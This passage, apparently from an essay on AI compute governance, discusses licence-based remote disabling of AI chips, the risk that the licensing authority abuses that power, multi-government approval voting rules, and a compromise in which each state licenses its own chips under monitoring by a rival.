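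The authority could also abuse its power. A government that controlled the licences could shut down a rival's economy or extract concessions in a trade dispute, and few states would buy chips on those terms if they had an alternative. One proposed safeguard is to require several governments to approve each licence. A chip stops working without enough approvals, so the voting rule determines how many governments it takes to switch the chips off. In a group of five, a single refusal would be enough if approval had to be unanimous, but it would take three refusals if a licence needed only three approvals.

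Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which each state would license its own chips, using a small set of approved machines whose communications the other state could monitor. A hidden cluster would need licences from those machines, so the other state would see the requests but could not block them. Two rivals could more plausibly accept this, because neither could disable the other's chips by withholding licences. It would not help a developer whose data centre a host state had seized, because the host could license the chips itself.
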